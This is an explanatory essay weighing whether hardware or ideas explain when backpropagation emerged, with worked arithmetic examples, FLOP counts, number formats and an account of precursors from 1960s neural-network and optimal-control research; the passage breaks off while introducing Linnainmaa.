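# Hardware or ideas? How credit for machine-learning breakthroughs is divided, from backpropagation and floating-point arithmetic to language models

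## What backpropagation computes and what it asks of a computer

In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Most current machine-learning systems are artificial neural networks, which are large collections of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers. Backpropagation is the standard method for adjusting those numbers. In one backward pass through the network, it computes how much each number contributed to the error.

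People who write the history of machine learning disagree about why its advances came when they did. Some credit hardware, arguing that the ideas already existed and researchers had to wait for machines fast enough to run them. Others credit ideas, arguing that researchers lacked a method, or the belief that one would work. A cognitive science textbook, LibreTexts' *Empiricism and Internal Representations*, credits the revival of neural networks in the 1980s to a mathematical discovery. Yann LeCun, in *Motivation of Deep Learning, and Its History and Inspiration* (2020), a lecture that students wrote up, gave slow multiplication before 1980 as one reason earlier researchers avoided the continuous neurons that backpropagation needs. Judging between these explanations requires knowing how much arithmetic backpropagation takes, and what kind.

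### Neurons, weights and error

An artificial neuron, or unit, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and turns the sum into a single output. A binary neuron outputs 1 if the sum passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, while a continuous neuron's output varies smoothly with the sum. Networks usually arrange their neurons in layers: an input layer that holds the data, an output layer that gives the answer, and any number of hidden layers between them.

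The classic demonstration that hidden layers matter is the exclusive-or problem, in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. *Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation*, a handbook chapter with exercises, shows why a single binary neuron cannot solve it. The threshold must be above zero, or the neuron would fire with both inputs off. Each weight must exceed the threshold, since either input alone should switch the neuron on. But the sum of the weights must stay below the threshold to keep the neuron off when both inputs are on, which is impossible if each weight already exceeds a positive threshold.

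Adding one hidden neuron removes the difficulty. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) drew a network of binary neurons whose hidden neuron turns on only when both inputs are on, and then cancels the output through a weight of −2. So binary networks with hidden layers can represent the answer. But they lack an automatic way to find the weights, because the training data give the correct output for the output neuron but not for the hidden one.

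Gradient descent is a general way of finding weights. It starts from a measure of error, commonly half the squared difference between the target and the actual output. The slope of that error with respect to a weight is how fast the error rises or falls as the weight changes slightly. Gradient descent uses these slopes to move every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

A binary neuron has no usable slope. If the weighted sum is 0.60 and the threshold is 0, raising one weight so that the sum becomes 0.61 leaves the output at 1. The error stays the same, so it doesn't show whether the change was a good one. The slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the output jumps. If a sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), replaces the step, the same change raises the output from 0.6457 to 0.6479. The direction and size of this small difference are all that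 gradient descent needs.

The function each neuron applies to its weighted sum must be nonlinear as well as smooth. If each neuron merely passed on its weighted sum, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, and the hidden units would add nothing. The function need not be the sigmoid. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) allowed any function with a bounded slope.

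### The forward and backward passes

Write oᵢ for the output of unit i, wⱼᵢ for the weight on the connection from unit i to unit j, and bⱼ for the bias of unit j. The forward pass computes two things for every unit, layer by layer:

netⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ oᵢ + bⱼ

oⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−netⱼ))

The backward pass gives each unit an error signal, δⱼ, which measures how fast the error would fall if the unit's weighted sum went up. For an output unit with target tⱼ it is

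δⱼ = (tⱼ − oⱼ) · oⱼ(1 − oⱼ)

The factor in front is the plain miss. The factor oⱼ(1 − oⱼ) is the slope of the sigmoid, which converts a change in the sum into a change in the output. A hidden unit has no target, and its signal comes from the units k that it feeds:

δⱼ = oⱼ(1 − oⱼ) · Σₖ δₖ wₖⱼ

This is the chain rule of calculus. A change in a hidden unit's output reaches the error only through its outgoing connections, so one multiplies each later error signal by the weight on the way to it and adds the results. Once a layer has its signals, the layer below can compute its own, and so on down to the first hidden layer. Every weight then changes by

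Δwⱼᵢ = η δⱼ oᵢ

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

The sigmoid's slope peaks at 0.25, when the output is 0.5, and shrinks towards zero as the output nears 0 or 1. An output unit that is near 1 when it should be 0 therefore has a large error but almost no error signal. The handbook chapter describes this problem and a remedy, a different measure of error in which the slope cancels out.

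A cruder way to get the same slopes is to nudge a single weight, run the whole network forward again, note the change in error, and repeat this for each weight in turn. With 1,000 weights, that takes about a thousand forward passes for one example, or some two million operations. Backpropagation gets all thousand slopes in about six thousand operations. The method is therefore an idea that reduces the need for hardware. On a network of that size, it speeds up the calculation as much as a machine about three hundred times faster would.

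### One training step in numbers

The example network has two inputs, two hidden units (A and B) and one output. Its training pattern is the exclusive-or case in which both inputs are 1 and the target is 0. The starting weights in the table below give A and B sums of 0.60 and −0.40, the same values the handbook's exercise starts with.

Applying the sigmoid gives outputs of 0.6457 for A and 0.4013 for B. The output unit's sum is 0.8 × 0.6457 − 0.5 × 0.4013 + 0.1 = 0.4159, and its output is 0.6025. The target is 0, so the error is ½ × 0.6025² = 0.1815.

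Going backward, the output unit's signal is (0 − 0.6025) × 0.6025 × 0.3975 = −0.1443. Hidden unit A gets 0.6457 × 0.3543 × 0.8 × (−0.1443) = −0.0264. For B the outgoing weight is negative, so the sign flips: 0.4013 × 0.5987 × (−0.5) × (−0.1443) = +0.0173. Output falls if A becomes less active or B more so, which is what the signs indicate. With a learning rate of 0.5 the changes are:

| Connection | Before | δ of receiving unit | Incoming value | Change | After |
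|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to A | 0.5000 | −0.0264 | 1 | −0.0132 | 0.4868 |
| Input 2 to A | 0.3000 | −0.0264 | 1 | −0.0132 | 0.2868 |
| Bias of A | −0.2000 | −0.0264 | 1 | −0.0132 | −0.2132 |
| Input 1 to B | −0.4000 | 0.0173 | 1 | 0.0087 | −0.3913 |
| Input 2 to B | 0.2000 | 0.0173 | 1 | 0.0087 | 0.2087 |
| Bias of B | −0.2000 | 0.0173 | 1 | 0.0087 | −0.1913 |
| A to output | 0.8000 | −0.1443 | 0.6457 | −0.0466 | 0.7534 |
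| B to output | −0.5000 | −0.1443 | 0.4013 | −0.0290 | −0.5290 |
| Bias of output | 0.1000 | −0.1443 | 1 | −0.0721 | 0.0279 |

Another forward pass with the same pattern gives an output of 0.572 instead of 0.602, and an error of 0.164 instead of 0.182. Training repeats this process over all the patterns, which require partly conflicting weight changes. The handbook's network solves exclusive-or in fewer than 300 passes through the four patterns.

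### Counting the arithmetic

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of the kind just shown. The forward pass uses two FLOPs per weight, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass uses four, because it multiplies an error signal by the weight and adds the product to the sum for the unit below, and also multiplies an error signal by an incoming value and adds the product to the weight's correction. The usual estimate is therefore six FLOPs per weight per training example.

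Rumelhart and colleagues noted in 1985 that the backward pass was "not unduly expensive", since the computation it needs grows with the network just as the forward pass's does. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used the figure of six operations per weight per training example to estimate the compute, or total calculation, behind their training runs. In a language model, an example is a token, which is a word or piece of a word. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Commission's guidelines describe a model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and put its training at 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs. Multiplying six by the number of weights and the number of tokens gives about the same total.

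The rule is approximate. Hobbhahn and Sevilla (2021) of Epoch AI counted the operations in each layer and measured several networks with a profiler, a program that records what the processor does. The backward pass usually took twice as much computation as the forward pass. It took only as much in the first layer, where no error signal has to travel further back, and three times as much in a network that updated its weights after very small batches of examples, because the update then adds a significant share of the computation. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also use a mechanism called attention, which compares tokens with one another and adds work beyond the six FLOPs per weight. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a part of *How To Scale Your Model*, estimates that this extra work is a small fraction of the total until the number of tokens in the text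 reaches several times the width of the network's layers.

For the small exclusive-or network, with six connection weights, the rule gives an estimate of 36 operations per example. Counting each addition, subtraction and multiplication in the step above gives 42, plus three evaluations of the sigmoid. Historical questions about whether a machine was fast enough usually involve differences in speed of a hundred or a thousand times, so an error of this size doesn't matter.

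The rule lets a historian convert a described experiment into hours on a given machine. Training a network of 1,000 weights for 100 passes through 1,000 examples takes about 600 million FLOPs. That would take nearly 17 hours on a computer that performs 10,000 FLOPs per second, and ten minutes on one that performs a million. A real program would take longer, because it also has to fetch numbers from memory and do bookkeeping.

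Backpropagation also needs memory, because the backward pass uses the outputs that the forward pass computed. The machine has to store those outputs or compute them again. In the exclusive-or network, they are three numbers. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that a modern network of 64 layers handling four million tokens at once would need about 84 terabytes to store them all. Engineers therefore usually store some and recompute the rest.

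### Fixed-point and floating-point numbers

The numbers in the worked step have fractional parts, which computers can store in two ways. In a fixed-point format, the machine stores a whole number and the programmer fixes where the point falls. A 16-bit word with 12 bits after the point covers the range from −8 to just under 8 in steps of 1/4096, or about 0.00024. Calculations use whole-number arithmetic with a shift after each multiplication. This is quick and needs no special circuits, but the programmer must ensure that no sum overflows the range and no important quantity is smaller than a step.

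Small quantities can cause trouble in backpropagation. The table's change of 0.0087 is about 35 steps in this format. If the learning rate is cut from 0.5 to 0.005, the change becomes 0.00009, which is less than half a step, so it rounds to zero and the weight stops changing. Longer words fix this because the steps are smaller, about four billionths with 28 bits after the point.

A floating-point format stores the digits and an exponent separately, as in scientific notation, so 0.00009 and 90,000 can be stored with the same number of significant digits. The programmer no longer has to plan the scale of every quantity, but each operation takes more work. To multiply, the machine multiplies the digits, adds the exponents, rounds, and shifts the result back into standard form. Before it can add two numbers, it must shift one of them until the exponents match.

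A computer with floating-point hardware has circuits that do all this in answer to one instruction. A computer without them can carry out the same steps in software, using many ordinary instructions. The answers can be identical, but the software is slower, often by a factor of ten or considerably more. Backpropagation therefore runs slowly without a floating-point unit, though a programmer willing to manage the scaling can avoid part of the slowdown by using fixed-point numbers. The equations require graded values with enough digits to register small changes, and these don't have to be stored in floating point.

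With binary neurons, every incoming value is 0 or 1, so the machine can compute the weighted sum without multiplying. It adds the weight when the input is 1 and skips it when the input is 0. This saves considerable time on a machine with slow multiplication.

### What a hardware explanation can claim

Theusual claim that backpropagation arrived in the 1980s combines three events: someone worked out the method, someone showed that it solved problems people cared about, and many researchers adopted it. These events can be years apart and can have different causes. Deriving the equations takes only pencil and paper, while showing that they work takes a computer for as long as the experiments last. Wide adoption requires affordable machines in many laboratories and researchers who are willing to be persuaded.

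Rumelhart and colleagues distinguished between the first two. They described their theoretical contribution as an efficient way of computing the slopes, and their empirical contribution as evidence that gradient descent seldom gets stuck in local minima, poor solutions from which every small step leads uphill. No derivation could have settled the second point. They also noted that David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently arrived at similar procedures.

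Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, treats the field's history as a controversy that closed against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. He even argues that the winning side's technical superiority results from such a closure and cannot be its cause. That seems too strong when researchers can watch a method's error fall on a screen. But it is hard to dispute the milder point that evidence does not spread by itself and that researchers choose which results to build on. A method's late adoption is therefore weak evidence that the hardware it needed arrived late.

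Hardware explanations also vary in the strength of their claims. The weakest claim is that machines of a certain speed were necessary. This is true of nearly everything in machine learning, and it explains little unless the number of operations required was near the limit of the best computers of the time. If an experiment needed an hour on a machine that universities had had for fifteen years, a lack of hardware doesn't explain why nobody ran it during those years, even though it needed a computer.

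The claim that hardware determined when a breakthrough happened is bolder. It requires that the idea was already in circulation, that adequate machines were not yet available, and that the result followed fairly soon after they appeared. Evidence that the people who had thought of the method did not believe it would work also counts against the claim.

Hardware may also have affected which of several rival ideas succeeded, by favouring the one that ran well on the equipment people happened to own. Here the dispute is over which method won, and dates do little to settle it. More useful evidence would be how well the losing method would have done on a machine built to suit it, but for most of the history nobody ran that comparison. LeCun's remark is relevant here because he describes slow multiplication as an incentive to prefer binary neurons, not as a barrier that ruled out continuous ones.

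## Binary neurons in the 1960s: did slow multiplication keep researchers from backpropagation?

Students at Yann LeCun's lecture at New York University on 27 January 2020 wrote down two reasons for the collapse of neural-network research in the late 1960s. First, researchers used binary neurons, and according to LeCun they had not thought of continuous ones and did not expect that gradients could train a network. Second, multiplying two numbers, especially floating-point numbers, was extremely slow before 1980, which gave researchers "another incentive" to avoid continuous neurons.

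A year earlier, LeCun (2019) had put more weight on the hardware. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, a paper for a conference of chip designers, he wrote that models from the 1950s to the 1980s used binary neurons largely because multiplication took too many resources, whether in analog electronics, digital circuits or software. He wrote that continuous neurons became practical only when workstations approached a million multiply-accumulate operations per second, each a multiplication followed by an addition to a running sum. He drew the general lesson that "the tools at our disposal fashion our thoughts more than we care to admit".

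If slow multiplication was the main reason, we would expect researchers to have considered continuous neurons and rejected them as too slow. We would also expect continuous neurons to have appeared wherever multiplication was fast, and resistance to them to have faded once fast multipliers arrived. The version in the lecture notes has another problem, because slow multiplication can't deter people from an idea they have never had. The two reasons are compatible only if the hardware made researchers so used to some designs that they didn't think of others. LeCun may have meant this, but it is much harder to test.

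### What a multiplication cost in 1955

A computer can calculate a weighted sum of binary inputs without multiplying, but a continuous input such as 0.6457 requires a multiplication for every weight. How much this mattered depended on the computer.

The IBM 704, introduced in 1954, was the first mass-produced computer with floating-point circuits. Its manual, IBM's *704 electronic data-processing machine* (1955), gives the time for each instruction in machine cycles of 12 microseconds:

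| Operation | Cycles | Microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point addition | 2 | 24 |
| Fixed-point multiplication | 20 | 240 |
| Floating-point addition | 7 (can vary) | 84 |
| Floating-point multiplication | 17 | 204 |

In fixed point, then, one multiplication took as long as ten additions, and LeCun is right that the difference was large. But the 704 multiplied floating-point numbers slightly faster than fixed-point ones, probably because it had to multiply 27-bit fractions instead of 35-bit words.

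The ratio of ten also exaggerates what a programmer would have saved, because a program has to fetch each input and keep count of where it is for either kind of neuron. With the 704's instructions, a bare loop for a binary neuron takes up to 8 cycles per weight to load the input, test it, add the weight and count down. A floating-point loop for a continuous neuron takes about 30 cycles to load the input, multiply it by the weight, add the running sum, store the sum again and count down. The continuous neuron therefore takes about 360 microseconds per weight, not quite four times the binary neuron's 96.

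The slowdown from continuous hidden units is smaller still when the data are black-and-white images, as they usually were. Suppose a network has 400 on/off pixels, 50 continuous hidden units and 10 outputs. It has 20,000 weights in the first layer and 500 in the second. Because the pixels are 0 or 1, the first layer needs only additions, both for the weighted sums and for the weight changes. If half the pixels are on, each training step needs about 20,000 additions, which take 0.48 seconds on the 704 in fixed point. The second layer needs about 1,500 multiplications, which take 0.36 seconds. Computing the sigmoids takes extra time unless the program looks them up in a table. Continuous hidden units therefore roughly double the running time of such a network.

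Very small experiments were feasible. The handbook exercise on exclusive-or needs at most 300 passes through four patterns, or about 50,000 operations. At 360 microseconds each, they take 18 seconds, and the sigmoids might double that. But by the manual's times, the 704 could do only about 3,500 floating-point multiply-accumulates per second, nearly 300 times too few to meet LeCun's threshold. Which comparison matters more depends on how large an experiment had to be to convince anyone.

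### When floating-point hardware arrived

"Before 1980" is a good cutoff for small computers, because that year Intel released the 8087, a chip that added floating-point arithmetic to its microprocessors. The IEEE 754 standard followed in 1985. It set common number formats and rounding rules so that a program gave the same answers on different machines, but it didn't make multiplication faster.

Large scientific computers had floating-point circuits a quarter of a century earlier. IBM made 123 of one such machine, the 704, between 1955 and 1960. Programmers on its predecessor, the 701, could use Speedcoding, a 1953 system that carried out floating-point operations in software. Access stayed uneven for years. When IBM shipped the cheaper 7040 in 1963, it still charged extra for floating-point arithmetic.

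A researcher with a small machine and no budget might therefore have had good reason to avoid multiplication. But Frank Rosenblatt, the best-known neural-network researcher of the period, had access to floating-point hardware for years while he was working on networks with binary hidden units. Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, had simulated his perceptron, a network of threshold units that learned to classify patterns, on a 704 in 1957. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), he also thanked the Atomic Energy Commission for the use of New York University's computing centre.

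### Weights made of wire and metal

Some of the most famous networks of the period didn't run on digital computers. The weights in Rosenblatt's Mark I perceptron were potentiometers turned by motors. The machine took its input from a grid of 20 by 20 photocells and had 512 hidden units and eight output units. It learned to identify the 26 letters of the alphabet in a fixed position, which Rosenblatt considered about the limit of its capacity.

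A potentiometer passes on an adjustable fraction of its input voltage. At a setting of 0.3, an input of 10 volts gives 3 volts, and an input of 6.457 volts gives about 1.94. The device multiplies in both cases, and an intermediate input requires nothing extra. LeCun himself describes a Bell Laboratories chip on which an array of resistors multiplied a whole list of inputs by a table of weights. For the forward pass, it is therefore hard to accept his statement that multiplication was prohibitively expensive in analog electronics too.

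His argument is stronger for learning. Backpropagation computes each weight change by multiplying an error signal by an incoming activity, and both vary continuously. A potentiometer can multiply a voltage by a fixed setting, but multiplying two changing voltages is much harder, and a learning network would need to do it at every weight. If the activities are binary, a switch is enough, since the correction is either applied or not. An engineer who wanted a machine that adjusted its own weights had a practical reason to like binary signals.

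Yet engineers used gradients in analog hardware. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff built ADALINE, a single neuron that classified patterns on a four-by-four grid. In the first version, an operator set the pattern with 16 switches, read the error from a voltmeter and corrected the weights by turning knobs. Later versions used memistors, electrochemical cells whose resistance changed as metal plated onto them or came off.

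ADALINE's final output was binary, but its learning rule used the continuous weighted sum before the threshold. It changed each weight in proportion to the incoming signal and to the difference between the target and that sum, which is gradient descent on the squared error. So at the start of the 1960s two well-known researchers, Widrow and Hoff, were training a neuron with gradients, on equipment that did the multiplying with almost no extra work. The lecture notes are wrong if they mean that nobody thought of using gradients. Widrow and Hoff lacked a way to extend them to a hidden layer.

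They tried with MADALINE, in which several ADALINEs received the same pattern and a final unit took a majority vote. When the vote was wrong, the training procedure selected the units that had voted wrongly and whose sums were closest to the threshold, and trained them to switch. This method disturbs the network as little as possible, but it works only because the designer has fixed the second layer in advance and knows how each vote affects the output.

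In an interview many years later, Widrow said that his group never found an algorithm for adapting both layers, though they had tried and had badly wanted something like backpropagation. He explained that their neurons had sharp quantizers (thresholds that turned a graded sum into one of two values), and that nobody knew at the time that backpropagation needs a smooth function. He remembered the obstacle as a lack of knowledge, but that isn't conclusive, because people recalling their own work after decades can overlook what their equipment made easy or hard. Still, Widrow's group already had the continuous sum on a voltmeter. They could have changed the circuit to pass that sum to the next layer through a smooth function, but they don't seem to have had a reason to.

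### Continuous units in Rosenblatt's book

Rosenblatt did consider continuous units and proved theorems about them. He began with the simplest kind, which passes on its weighted sum unchanged. A network of these units is nearly useless for recognising shapes. Rosenblatt proved that it cannot tell two patterns apart if each can appear anywhere on the grid, because every photocell then responds to the two classes in the same proportion.

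He next kept the hidden units binary and made the output unit continuous. His correction procedure could then bring the output arbitrarily close to any set of target values the network could produce. He suggested using such a unit to measure the size of an object, or the position of its centre, and feeding the result back to the optical system to keep the object in view.

Rosenblatt also tried different output functions for the hidden units and concluded that many of them "seem to work quite well". But his learning rule limited what the network could learn. One of his examples has a single input with a strength of 0, 1 or 2, and two hidden units. The first passes on the strength and the second passes on its square. The required outputs are 0, +1 and −1. Weights of 2.5 and −1.5 solve the problem, since 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 and 2 × 2.5 − 4 × 1.5 = −1. Rosenblatt's procedure can't find these weights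 because it changes the weights of all active units by the same amount. The two units are always active together, so weights that start equal stay equal.

Gradient descent can handle this case. It changes each weight in proportion to the signal passing through it, so an input of strength 2 moves the second weight twice as far as the first, and the two separate. Widrow and Hoff were using this rule on ADALINE. Although Rosenblatt had continuous units and a problem suited to gradient descent, he used random changes instead, and proved that they would eventually reach an approximate solution.

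Some thirty pages later, in a chapter on training the connections into the hidden layer, he faced the question that backpropagation answers: what should a hidden unit do when the output is wrong? Here the hidden units were on/off again. He called his answer a "back-propagating error correction procedure", and it worked roughly as follows:

- If a hidden unit is on and is pushing an output the wrong way, mark it, with a certain probability, as one that should be off.
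- If it is off and would push the output the right way, mark it, with another probability, as one that should be on.
- If it is off and its connection has the wrong sign or is zero, mark it as one that should be on, but with a smaller probability.
- Change the active connections into each marked unit by a fixed amount in the direction required.

Rosenblatt made the corrections probabilistic because he had found a case in which a deterministic rule fails. If a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs starts with all its weights equal, such a rule always leaves the hidden units in the same state and gives them the same correction, so they can never learn to compute different things. Random starting weights, which researchers now use, would have solved the problem just as well.

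He proved that if a solution exists, the procedure finds it in finite time with probability 1, provided the hidden-to-output weights are limited in size. His colleague Carl Kesler simulated the procedure on sets of 20 networks, each with 50 hidden units, which had to distinguish horizontal from vertical bars. Learning became unstable when the probabilities were too high, because the hidden layer changed while the output weights were still adjusting to its old arrangement.

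The procedure sends back only a direction, on or off. A continuous hidden unit would also have supplied how far the error falls for a small change in that unit, and most of the random choices could have been dropped. Rosenblatt had published continuous units and backward-travelling errors in the same book but did not combine them. He described his neuron as a direct descendant of the one that McCulloch and Pitts had proposed, not as a way to save computation, although fixed corrections need no multiplication. He wrote that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition".

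### The belief that neurons send only bits

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published their model of the neuron in 1943. They reasoned that because a nerve cell either fires or does not, they could treat its activity as a true or false statement and describe a network of cells using logic. No stored-program computer yet existed to simulate such a network. The binary neuron came from physiology and logic, not from a need to avoid slow multiplication, though its simple arithmetic may have helped keep it popular.

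Nor did the belief give way when the arithmetic improved. In the mid-1980s Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three authors of the 1986 papers on backpropagation, asked his research group for a volunteer to program the method. None of his ten or so students wanted to. Real neurons can send each other only bits, they told him, so a network of neurons that exchange real numbers was ridiculous. Hinton wrote the program himself, in a weekend. (Marvin Minsky had given much the same objection to Paul Werbos, an early inventor of the method, in the 1970s.)

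The students were working on Boltzmann machines, networks of binary neurons that switch on and off at random with probabilities that depend on their inputs. Terrence Sejnowski, who had developed them with Hinton, found backpropagation about ten times faster when he tried it. If the students had wanted to save computer time, they would therefore have chosen continuous neurons. They preferred the slower method because they thought it was more like a brain.

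This is the best evidence against the 2019 version of LeCun's claim. If researchers used binary neurons mainly because multiplication was slow, that reason had largely gone by then, and the students' objection should have gone too. A defender could reply that a generation trained on slow machines taught the next one to think in binary terms, even after the machines got faster. Perhaps it did, but the binary neuron dates from 1943, which is too early for LeCun's explanation of how the habit began.

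The milder version of his claim is more plausible. Multiplication took ten times as long as addition, binary signals simplified learning circuits, and people who already believed in binary neurons had no reason to use slower continuous ones. Slow multiplication could have discouraged aimless experiments with continuous units, and such experiments sometimes lead to discoveries. But it can't explain why researchers in Buffalo and at Stanford, who did use continuous quantities, failed to find backpropagation.

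### Backpropagation without multiplication

There is also evidence that backpropagation doesn't need multiplication. In *Backpropagation without Multiplication* (1993), Simard and Graf of AT&T Bell Laboratories trained networks using only additions and shifts. They wanted a design for a small, fast chip, and multipliers would have taken up most of its area.

They rounded the unit outputs, the error signals and the learning rate to powers of two. Multiplying a binary number by a power of two only moves its digits, just as multiplying a decimal number by 100 moves them two places. To multiply a weight of 0.75 by an activity of ¼, the machine shifts the weight two places to the right and gets 0.1875. The number formats were:

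| Quantity | Format |
|---|---|
| Weights | 16-bit fixed point |
| Unit outputs | sign and 3-bit exponent |
| Error signals | sign and 5-bit exponent |
| Learning rate | sign and 4-bit exponent |

Rounded outputs bring back Widrow's difficulty, because a unit that can take only a few values computes a step function, whose slope is zero or infinite. Simard and Graf used the step function in the forward pass and the slope of a ramp in the backward pass. That slope is not the true one, but it gives a useful direction for adjusting the weights. The old binary threshold, with only two levels, was too crude and performed poorly, but a handful of levels was enough.

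Their main test was a five-layer network for handwritten digits, with 800 digits for training and 2,000 for testing. They say it had more than 100,000 weights, but this must count connections, many of which shared a weight, since the largest network in the paper had 17,000 adjustable numbers. Recognition was as accurate as with full precision, and learning was no slower. Even shorter exponents were enough in this test, with two bits for the unit outputs and four for the error signals.

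In a longer run with the 17,000-weight network and 60,000 digits, the training error fell below 1% in 20 passes, about the usual time, but the rounded network took twice as long to reach the same performance on the test digits. Simard and Graf blamed the rounding of the output units, which was unnecessary because nothing multiplies those values. They expected better results without it but did not run that experiment.

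Learning still works when numbers are rounded to a power of two, which can change them by a third, because the error signals are already noisy. One training digit pushes a weight up and the next pushes it down, and late in training the average push was ten to a hundred times smaller than the typical variation around it. Rounding makes some pushes a little too strong and others a little too weak, but it never reverses one.

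If the relative rounding error is spread evenly between −⅓ and +⅓, each layer multiplies the average squared signal by 1 + 1/27, and so its typical size by about 1.02. After ten layers the noise has grown by a factor of 1.2. A learning rate 10 to 20% lower would compensate, but Simard and Graf left the rate unchanged in their simulations.

On an IBM 704, replacing multiplications with shifts would have saved a lot of time. A shift took 24 microseconds, or more for longer shifts, so a shift and an addition took at least 48 microseconds, compared with 264 for a fixed-point multiplication and an addition. A programmer in 1960 could have done this on the machine. But Simard and Graf knew that backpropagation worked before they began to simplify it, and nobody in 1960 knew that. Their result shows that it was possible to work around slow multiplication, but not that someone without the method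 would have looked for a way to do so.

### Range and precision

The formats also separate range from precision, which floating-point arithmetic provides together. Range is the distance between the largest and smallest sizes a number can have, and precision is how finely the format distinguishes sizes that are close together. An error signal with a sign and a four-bit exponent can be as large as 1 or as small as 1/32,768, but it has no values between ½ and 1. The network still learned with error signals that had a wide range and hardly any precision.

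Weights need more precision because they accumulate small changes, which coarse steps would round away. Other researchers had tried to restrict the weights to powers of two, which severely hurt performance, according to Simard and Graf. Some had to keep a separate, accurate copy of the weights and update that.

Current practice divides the work in a similar way. By 2019 graphics processors and Google's own chips supported training with 16-bit floating-point numbers, half the usual length. LeCun also described an eight-bit logarithmic format, which stores the exponent of a number and so replaces multiplication with addition. A trained image-recognition network lost almost no accuracy when it ran in that format. In the talk accompanying his paper, he said that deep learning might require engineers "to reinvent the way we do arithmetic in circuits" (Facebook, 2019).

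Training has since moved to even lower precision. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 language model, released in December 2024, with most of the multiplications in eight-bit floating point. In 2025 researchers at Nvidia trained a model of 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens with most of the multiplications in a four-bit format. That format can represent only eight magnitudes, from zero to six, so each group of 16 numbers shares a scale factor that extends the range. As in 1993, higher precision was used where small changes accumulate, in this case in a copy of the weights that the training program kept.

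Full floating-point arithmetic also makes failed experiments easier to interpret, which may be the best argument for a hardware explanation here. LeCun advised researchers to keep 32-bit numbers for exploratory work, even where shorter ones would do, so that when an experiment failed they could be sure the arithmetic was not to blame. Someone testing an unproven learning method in fixed point on a small 1960s computer would not have had that assurance. If the weights stopped moving, the cause might have been a bad idea or a badly chosen scale. But this uncertainty could have held back only someone who already had the method and was trying it out.

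## Backpropagation before 1986: a method that existed and was not taken up

Several people did have the method in the 1960s. Most of them worked in aerospace, and they used it to plan flights.

### Steering backwards from the target

Optimal control is the mathematics of steering a system well over time. A pilot who wants to climb as fast as possible must choose an angle at every moment of the climb. An engineer can simulate the flight with trial angles, see how far it misses the goal, and work out how each angle should have been different. Backpropagation works out the same thing for the weights of a network.

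In an essay on the method's history, Liu explains the link using a car whose driver controls only the pedal. In a version with small numbers, the car starts at rest at position 0 and should be at position 5 after three seconds. Each second, it moves forward by its current speed, then loses a tenth of that speed to friction and gains speed equal to the pedal setting. With a pedal setting of 1 throughout, it reaches position 2.9, which is 2.1 short.

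We calculate the signals backward, starting with the last second. The speed after the third second gets a signal of 0 because it comes too late to move the car. The speed after the second second moves the car once, so its signal is 2.1. The speed after the first second moves the car once directly, and nine-tenths of it carries over to move the car again, so its signal is 2.1 + 0.9 × 2.1 = 3.99. The pedal feeds directly into the speed, so it gets the same signals. The last column shows the settings after changing each by one-tenth of its signal.

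| Second | Pedal | Position after | Speed after | Signal | New pedal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.99 | 1.399 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.10 | 1.210 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.9 | 2.71 | 0 | 1.000 |

With the new settings the car reaches 3.87. Each second corresponds to a layer of a network, and the pedal settings to adjustable weights. Control engineers call the backward signals adjoint variables, or costates.

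In 1960, Henry Kelley, an engineer at Grumman Aircraft, published a gradient method for improving flight paths. His example was a spacecraft sailing from Earth's orbit to that of Mars on the pressure of sunlight. Arthur Bryson and several colleagues developed similar methods over the next two years, and in 1962 Stuart Dreyfus of the RAND Corporation gave a simpler derivation from the chain rule. Boeing engineers later wrote a program for NASA that improved the path of a supersonic airliner from the start of its climb to its descent. Stein, Matthews and Frenk describe the program's method as steepest ascent, which is gradient descent with the sign reversed. The program ran on an IBM 7094, a successor to the 704.

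None of these people was thinking about neural networks. Yann LeCun wrote in 1988 that some control algorithms resemble backpropagation so closely that one could credit the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin with discovering it in the 1950s. Olazaran sees no point in looking for such resemblances unless someone used control theory to build a learning algorithm. That is sensible for a history of influence, but the resemblance matters for a hardware explanation because it means that computers of the early 1960s could carry out the calculation.

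They were applying it to a smaller problem, though. A simulated flight with 500 time steps of 100 operations each would take 50,000 operations, and the backward calculation might add 100,000. A network with 1,000 weights and 1,000 training examples needs six million operations for each pass through the examples, forty times the total for the flight. The network's weights also have to suit all its examples at once, whereas a flight planner needs a good path for only one flight.

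### Amari and Linnainmaa

In 1967 Shun'ichi Amari, a mathematical engineer in Japan, proposed training pattern classifiers, including ones with hidden units, by gradient descent, with a small change after each example. In a book published in Japanese the next year, he reported a simulation by his student Saito in which a network with two adjustable layers learned to separate classes that a single layer could not.

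David Rumelhart, who co-wrote the 1986 papers, later said he believed Amari had discovered the method independently but "didn't do anything with it". That sounds too harsh given Saito's simulation. The simulation also shows that a small success on a 1960s computer was not enough to start a revival, although a report in English might have had a better chance.

Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, came to the method through the problem of rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic. Each operation can add a small error, which later operations pass on. According to Griewank's *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (2012), Linnainmaa was in a Copenhagen park one afternoon in 1970 when he thought of a way to estimate the combined effect of these errors.

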